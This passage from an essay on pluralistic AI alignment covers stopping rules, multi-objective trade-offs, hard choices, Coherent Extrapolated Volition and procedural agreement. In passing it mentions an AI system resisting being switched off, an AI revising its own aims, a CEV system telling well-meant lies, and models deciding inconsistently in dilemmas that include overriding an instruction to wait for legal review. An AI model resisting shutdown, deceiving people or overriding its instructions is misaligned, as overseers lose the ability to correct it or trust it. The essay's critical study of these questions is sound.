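| (0, 4.25), start | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 | 13.29 | 69.76 |
| (3.91, 2.32) | 6.23 | 14.04 | 80.46 |
| (4.25, 0), end | 4.25 | 12.74 | 84.96 |

The first evaluator wants to stop at (3.32, 3.32), the second at (3.91, 2.32), and the third never wants to stop. The instruction "stop when things get worse" is therefore incomplete until somebody decides whose judgement counts.

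One answer is to stop optimising as soon as anybody would lose. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes such a rule for a designer who knows only that the true reward lies within some distance of the proxy. Training stops before it would lower the reward under any function in that range. If we replace the designer's candidates with the three evaluators' objectives, the optimiser stops at (3.32, 3.32). There, the second evaluator scores 0.75 points less than in their favourite state, and the third about 15 less. The paper acknowledges the same drawback in the designer's case, where guarding against every candidate may stop training while the true reward is still rising.

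The evaluators could instead vote on each step. Each evaluator's preferences have a single peak along this path, so by Black's theorem a majority would stop at the second evaluator's favourite point. Either way, the stopping point implies a weighting of the aims. For example, stopping at (3.91, 2.32) gives the same result as maximising 3x + y. *SAHOO* (2026) makes a similar point about self-improving AI systems, where different stopping rules lead to different balances between gains in ability and drift from the intended behaviour.

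Neth lists further problems. The harm may appear only after a delay, or a natural disaster may make things worse while optimising the proxy is doing good. Laws or institutions may make it hard to stop, and an AI system might resist being switched off. Optimising the proxy could also do harm from the first step, in which case people would have gained nothing by the time they stopped. Using several proxies is safer, but they can all miss something that nobody can measure.

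### Does every rule hide a single objective?

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that keeping several undominated options only delays the problem, because the system has to pick one when it acts. Spizzirri sees a problem with each of the three ways it can do so. Using hidden weights brings back the common scale that the method was supposed to avoid, breaking the tie arbitrarily gives up the claim to follow human values, and asking a person is impractical if it has to happen every time. A system that moderates online content, for example, may have to balance free expression against safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy for every disputed post.

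Roijers and colleagues, who defend multi-objective methods, accept part of this. They say the step from several values to one may be "implicit and hidden" in someone's thoughts, but it still happens before anyone carries out a plan.

This is hard to deny as a description of one choice, because we can always write down a function that assigns 1 to the chosen option and 0 to everything else. But such a function doesn't explain the choice, and there may be no single objective behind several choices. A head teacher who satisfices takes whichever of C and D she sees first, and no fixed ranking can put each strictly above the other. The AI system that put obedience first had no single objective either.

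The objection works better against soft trade-offs like the one Smith and colleagues use. A commenter on their post asked whether this was just ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated objective. One of the researchers replied that their agent learns the value of each aim separately and combines the values only when it chooses an action. This separation matters mainly because, as the commenter said, people can inspect the separate values and change how the agent combines them while it is running.

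Keeping the aims separate does delay the choice between them, but the delay can be useful. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system whose operator must balance passengers' time against pollution, while the price of pollution credits changes from day to day. Working out a new plan every morning might take too long, but an operator that has already found the best plan for each possible price only has to look up today's. They also imagine a new train line that would spoil a beautiful view. A committee may be unable to say in advance how many minutes of travel time the view is worth, but it can still compare two specific plans, one with the line and one without.

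People can also choose a general rule instead of judging every case individually. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes a study by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues of how far a donated liver should travel. Wider sharing gives the sickest patients a better chance wherever they live, but longer journeys can damage the organ. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules using American patient records, and plotted the results for total deaths, regional differences and distance travelled. They left policymakers to choose among the rules that couldn't be improved on one measure without doing worse on another. Once policymakers pick a rule, it ranks the patients automatically whenever a liver becomes available.

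This seems a good answer to Spizzirri when the same kind of choice keeps coming up, but it is less convincing when the aims change. Spizzirri gives the example of an AI system trained to be transparent, in the sense of explaining itself clearly. If it later becomes able to give clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers, people have to decide which kind of transparency they wanted. They can't settle that using a set of plans the system worked out earlier. Spizzirri also accepts that fixed aims are often good enough for limited tools under outside supervision.

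### Can a machine recognise a hard choice?

An AI system has to identify a hard choice before it can ask for help with it. Wang defines a hard choice as one between incomparable options, and he argues that neither weighted sums nor sets of undominated options can pick out such cases. A weighted sum always gives a winner or a tie. A set of undominated options includes incomparable pairs, but also pairs that are equally good and pairs where the answer is obvious. For example, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both be undominated if eating cake is one of the aims.

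Wang proposes giving the system several reasonable sets of weights. If the same option scores highest under every set, the system prefers it. If the options tie under every set, the system is indifferent. If the results differ between sets, the choice is hard. This closely resembles the method that used several functions to represent the accountant's and musician's careers. Wang's example is a choice between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. We can extend it with some numbers and a third option, a cheap beach resort.

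| | Savings | Architecture | Total with savings at 0.4 | Total with savings at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 8 | 5 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Lisbon with a cheaper flight | 8.5 | 5 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| Barcelona | 5 | 8 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Beach resort | 9 | 1 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

Lisbon and Barcelona each rank first under one set of weights, so choosing between them is hard, and a cheaper flight to Lisbon doesn't settle it. The resort is undominated because it saves the most money, but both sets of weights rank it below both cities, so the system can reject it without treating that choice as hard.

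Wang presents this as a conceptual proposal and has not tested it. Which choices count as hard depends heavily on who decides which weights are reasonable. If savings could have any weight from 0 to 1, the resort would be a hard choice too, and if only one weight were allowed, no choice would be hard. It is also doubtful that the system would recognise incomparability. A designer who believed in one correct weight but didn't know it could build the same system and get the same disagreements. Wang says the two designs differ because one deals with ignorance and the other with values, but that difference lies in how people interpret the output.

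A chatbot can describe a choice as hard, but Wang argues that it is predicting what a decision-maker would say, not weighing aims of its own. Wang adds that the data to train it properly would be difficult to collect, because few people reliably distinguish incomparable options from equal ones. An accurate prediction might still be enough for someone who only wants a warning before making a decision.

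There is some evidence that current chatbots aren't good at noticing related problems. Bao and colleagues gave four models 91 prompts involving conflicting aims, disagreement between the people affected or missing information. The models both recognised the problem and handled it appropriately in only 13.7% of the 364 answers, or 27.2% counting partial successes. One typical failure was to present the mainstream view as if nobody disagreed. The researchers designed the prompts to expose such failures, so the figures don't show how often they occur in ordinary use. The figures also don't show whether a system with several sets of weights would do better.

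Wang sees three ways for a system to proceed once it has identified a hard choice. One is to pick at random, which seems fine for choosing a holiday but not for Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and looking after his mother. Another is to reconsider what it cares about, as people sometimes do. Wang doubts that any current system can do this the way people do, and an AI system that revised its own aims might end up pursuing ones that nobody wanted.

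The remaining option is to hand the choice to a person. A self-driving car often has to act too quickly for that, but officials deciding how to allocate livers have time. Even then, patients in different regions, surgeons and taxpayers may each want somebody different to decide.

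## Can agreement on a procedure replace agreement on the preferred state?

Even if the three groups at the school never agree on a curriculum, they might agree on a way of choosing one, such as a vote, a lottery or a panel of parents. Similarly, people can accept a court's authority before they know its verdict. Gaus's Open Society also relied on the hope that people with rival ideals could share some rules.

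Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, gives an analogy from physics. Two scientists disagree about the electron's mass by a factor of a million. Neither wants an AI system programmed with the other's figure, and a figure in between would satisfy neither. But both might accept a system that works out the mass from the evidence.

The analogy is weaker for contested values. Both scientists think there is a correct mass that experiments can reveal, but the school's groups may not believe anything similar about the curriculum. They would need some other reason to accept a procedure, for example that it treats them fairly.

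### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI system should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and decides on box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *volition* is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. To *extrapolate* people's volition is to predict what they would want if all four of the proposal's conditions were met.

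Yudkowsky describes three things that can go wrong with such a prediction:

- *Spread*: the prediction is uncertain. For example, there may be a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle*: the person's wishes conflict. She won't want the banana if she gets it, and will complain if she doesn't.
- *Distance*: the extrapolated wish would be hard to explain to her as she is now.

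"Coherent" here means that many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might count for less than a strong, clear one held by 10%, so this differs from a majority vote. The system also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

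Where extrapolated wishes diverge, the system leaves the options open. In Arbital's example, it would stop a rogue AI from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want the AI stopped, but would let people choose their own pizza toppings. If people's wishes seemed to diverge about everything, the designers should suspect that they had defined extrapolation badly. Yudkowsky wanted the system to fail safely in that case, by asking a programmer or shutting down rather than guessing.

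Extrapolation could settle the factual part of the school's dispute, such as whether exam teaching gets more pupils into university. If the groups still ranked the states the same way, the system would leave the curriculum alone. Not intervening works for pizza, because each person can choose a topping, but the school has to teach something, and by default the curriculum stays at P, which is group 3's favourite state and group 2's worst.

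Nobody has carried out such an extrapolation, so there is no direct evidence of how much people's wishes would converge. A participant in the online discussion *CEV* argues that more extrapolation makes agreement harder. This seems plausible for at least one part of the definition. Better information might bring a devout person and a secular person closer together, but they could move further apart if each became more like the person they wish to be.

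Yudkowsky replies that CEV is only a starting point. He thinks the system should first find out what people would want instead of CEV, which might be a legislature, a constitution or no AI system at all. He prefers to start with a collective procedure because it could later give each person separate control, whereas a system that began with separate control would have no way to revise the rules governing how people's wishes interact.

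### Who counts, and what happens if nobody agrees

Arbital argues that people can accept CEV now because nobody knows what it would recommend. Alice can't easily persuade others that the system should extrapolate her wishes and ignore Bob's, so the obvious compromise is to include everyone alive. A commenter on the entry replies that other compromises are just as natural. The system could give equal weight to every creature whose wishes it can extrapolate, or to everyone who has ever lived. It could also weight people by their present influence, which would give powerful people less reason to oppose the project. Arbital answers that living people are the ones who can support or oppose the project, and that they can still choose to protect animals or honour the dead. This is a practical case for one set of weights, but someone who thinks animals deserve their own votes could reject it without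 making a mistake.

A procedure also needs a rule for what happens if people can't agree. Suppose someone proposes choosing P, E or W by a fair lottery. The groups' average scores would again be 5.3, 5 and 5.7, so whether each group accepts depends on what it would get without the lottery.

| Without agreement, the school gets | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (present school) | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
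| E (more exam teaching) | Refuses | Indifferent | Accepts |
| W (wider curriculum) | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| C (compromise) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The same lottery can win unanimous support or be rejected by two groups out of three, depending on the fallback.

The choice of fallback could be disastrous for a powerful AI system. One version of CEV lets delegates for each person bargain in a kind of parliament, on the understanding that a randomly chosen delegate will decide everything if they fail to agree. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and that the suffering would be 100 times as bad as the best future would be good. If the best future is worth 1 to each of the others and an empty one is worth 0, the random choice is worth

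0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

The other 99% would therefore do better to give the cruel minority everything it asks for, provided it agrees not to hurt them. In a 2023 note on the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with this objection and accepts that it rules out the random fallback.

Other voting rules have different weaknesses, according to the essay *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. If the system always follows a united majority, 51% of people can have it hurt the other 49%, even if the majority cares only slightly about doing so. The system could instead rescale everyone's utilities so that each person's scores have the same variance across the options, then add them up. But this favours anyone with a single obsession. Suppose there are 10,000 options. Bob scores one of them at 1 and the rest at 0, while everybody else scores half the options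 at 1 and half at 0. After rescaling, Bob's favourite is about 100 points above his other options, whereas everybody else's good options are only 2 points above their bad ones. Bob can therefore outvote about 50 people who all think his favourite is bad, or about 500 if there are a million options.

As a safeguard, Arbital suggests that the people who build the system extrapolate their own wishes separately and use the result only to approve or reject the plan based on everyone's wishes. If the plan failed this check, the system would try again without the parts of anyone's wishes that would ignore other people if given unchecked power. If the second plan also failed, the system would shut down. The safeguard would protect artificial beings, for instance, if most people turned out to be willing to enslave them. It would also give the builders a veto that nobody else has.

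### Rules for particular jobs

People may find it easier to agree on how an AI system should do one job than on what the whole world should be like. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that each system should follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people with a stake in it. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A good assistant should respect its user's values without manipulating her, refuse to harm others for her, and help her think through a hard choice without pretending to know the answer.

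For example, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that could write copyrighted stories. A company that counted their answers equally would build one, but a negotiated standard could give copyright holders a veto. The users' answers would still be useful evidence of what they enjoy, but they wouldn't determine whether the chatbot should write such stories.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer several replies to the worry that negotiations will fail. Designers could use the rules that people would have agreed to, although somebody then has to predict those rules, as with CEV. If a system hardly affects anyone else, people who disagree can each run their own. Where systems could seriously harm outsiders, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that everyone will at least accept minimum safety standards. They also argue, but don't test, that agreeing on such rules is far easier than agreeing on one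 ranking of all outcomes. This is plausible, since people can agree to ban fabricating evidence without comparing the value of music and exams.

The school's groups could probably agree that the head teacher should publish exam results honestly, stay within her budget and not favour her own children. She could follow all these rules at P, E or W. With enough pupils and money for three schools, each group could have its own curriculum. Otherwise, the original dispute would remain.

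### Asking people to find common ground

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments by researchers at Google DeepMind that tested whether an AI system can help people agree. The system, called the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free and equal discussion can lead to agreement. Small groups of people in Britain wrote their opinions on public policy questions. A language model then drafted statements intended to express each group's common ground, and a second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts. The system applied a voting rule to these predictions to select a draft, then revised it in response to the members' criticisms.

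More than 5,700 people took part in the research. When members compared the system's statements with a human mediator's, they preferred the system's 56% of the time. Their views also tended to move closer together. An online citizens' assembly designed to represent the British population produced similar results.

These results show that people can sometimes find more common ground than they started with, but 56% is only slightly more than half, and endorsing a statement is easier than accepting a decision. All three groups at the school could agree that "pupils deserve good results and a broad education" and still want different timetables. The system also had its own objective, which was to find statements that group members would endorse, and the designers' choice of voting rule affected how much a dissenter's view counted.

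AI companies have also asked the public about their rules. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from different countries to rank possible chatbot answers to contentious prompts, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. People mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages and declined or postponed other changes. The public had some influence on the rules, but OpenAI chose the questions and made the final decisions.

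### A floor beneath the disagreements

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, don't think negotiation alone is safe. If everyone accepts bribery, they may negotiate a rule that permits it. Kazeev and Phan propose that every AI system should aim for competence, within requirements of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no group can vote to remove. Systems could adapt to different cultures and values only if they met these requirements.

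Kazeev and Phan treat accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints, so a system can't trade them for better results. It can write a persuasive sales pitch but can't invent a customer's testimonial. It can't exaggerate a treatment's benefits, even to get a patient to take the medicine. Yudkowsky's CEV system, by contrast, would deceive people if it concluded that humanity, on reflection, would approve of some well-meant lies.

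They argue that each part of the floor has an external test, so the floor isn't just another set of preferences. Accuracy depends on the facts, competence on outcomes, honesty on whether a system says what it represents as true, and lawfulness on whether rules apply predictably to everyone. But somebody has to choose an outcome before it can measure competence. Kazeev and Phan accept this, noting that people could judge advice about education by its effects on earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion. They leave the choice between disputed goals to the part of their scheme that allows for different values. Their floor would therefore stop the head teacher from lying about exam results, but it wouldn't help her choose between E and W.

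It may also permit some values that Kazeev and Phan want to exclude. They cite an estimate that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 worldwide experience violent discipline in a given month, and note that physical punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. An accurate AI system would have to tell parents about the evidence of harm. But a parent could accept that evidence, obey the law, tell the truth and still believe in smacking. Somebody would have to add a judgement about how to treat children to forbid the system from helping that parent.

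Some of their survey evidence is also weaker than it looks. They report that 68% of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but someone can believe that and still hate it.

A less demanding minimum standard might be easier to accept. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) ask only that an AI system's decisions meet four conditions. The decisions should be predictable, shouldn't depend on irrelevant wording, and shouldn't switch back and forth as the stakes rise. The system also shouldn't choose an option when everyone affected prefers another that the authorities explicitly permit. This last condition is still a moral commitment, as Libert et al. acknowledge, but a fairly modest one.

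Libert and colleagues tested nine leading models in three simulated dilemmas, with 10,500 decisions per model. In one dilemma, a system monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak but has been told to wait for legal review. The researchers reworded each situation without changing the relevant facts. In the most extreme case, the rewording changed how often a model took the measured action by 99 percentage points. No model behaved consistently across all three dilemmas. Three invented dilemmas can't show how these models behave in general, but people who negotiate a rule for an AI system need to check that it will apply the rule the same way when someone rephrases the request.

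Kazeev and Phan's floor limits what a procedure can decide, but people still need a procedure for setting and revising it. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor with their reasons, so that researchers, regulators and affected communities can challenge it. They think this requires no new institution, because benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already do much of what is needed. But people choose what those bodies test, and Kazeev and Phan admit that how strictly a system applies the honesty rule depends partly on what users will tolerate.

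### When people disagree about the procedure

People who need a procedure because they disagree about outcomes may also disagree about procedures. They then seem to need another procedure to choose between those, which starts a regress. Disagreement about procedures is likely because, by Arrow's theorem, every voting rule has to give up some reasonable condition.

For example, if the school holds two votes and drops the loser of the first, each of the three possible voting orders leads to a different group's favourite state. Groups that can predict this will rank the orders as they rank the states. A majority vote on the order would then produce the same cycle as a vote on the curriculum. Yudkowsky recognises a similar problem for the builders of an AI system, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

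The result of a procedure can also become a single objective. Suppose an AI system works out what humanity wants and then pursues it with great power. For someone who rejects the result, this may be little better than a system that pursues one person's wishes. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* makes this point using the example of Steve, an ordinary person with no special influence over the project. A clever system will find ways to achieve its goals for him, so he needs some influence over which goals it adopts, and one vote among billions doesn't give him that.

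People may still agree on procedures more widely than on outcomes, particularly before they can predict who will win. If no group knew how the others ranked the states, none would have an obvious reason to fight over the order of the votes. The evidence for this is indirect. The Habermas Machine experiments show that discussion can increase agreement on statements, and OpenAI's survey found broad agreement with existing rules, but neither tested whether people who disagree about an outcome will accept a common procedure for deciding it. The school's lottery also shows that wide agreement may depend on the fallback being bad enough.

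Another reply is that a procedure need not be perfect if people can revise its decisions. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats alignment as a continuing task for institutions, which should let affected communities challenge and change decisions about AI systems. OpenAI's changes to its Model Spec show that a company can revise its rules after consulting people, but not that people whose views lost out can force it to. Revision also helps less when a decision is irreversible. Yudkowsky considered letting one person, a "Last Judge", review the predicted future and accept or reject it before the system acted. But he noted that many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including its interracial marriages, and might have vetoed it.

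More direct evidence that losers can accept a fair process comes from *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), for which the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and courts. People who thought the authorities had treated them fairly were more likely to regard those authorities as legitimate, even when they hadn't got the result they wanted. Tyler didn't assign people to fair or unfair treatment, so other differences between them may explain part of this. The study concerned everyday dealings with the law, and a group that loses every important vote may be less willing to accept the process.

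The groups at the school could reduce that risk by taking turns, with equal periods at P, E and W. Over a full cycle, each group's average score would be the same as in the lottery, and none would stay in its worst state permanently. But reorganising the school costs money each time, and a child could leave the school before their group's turn comes.
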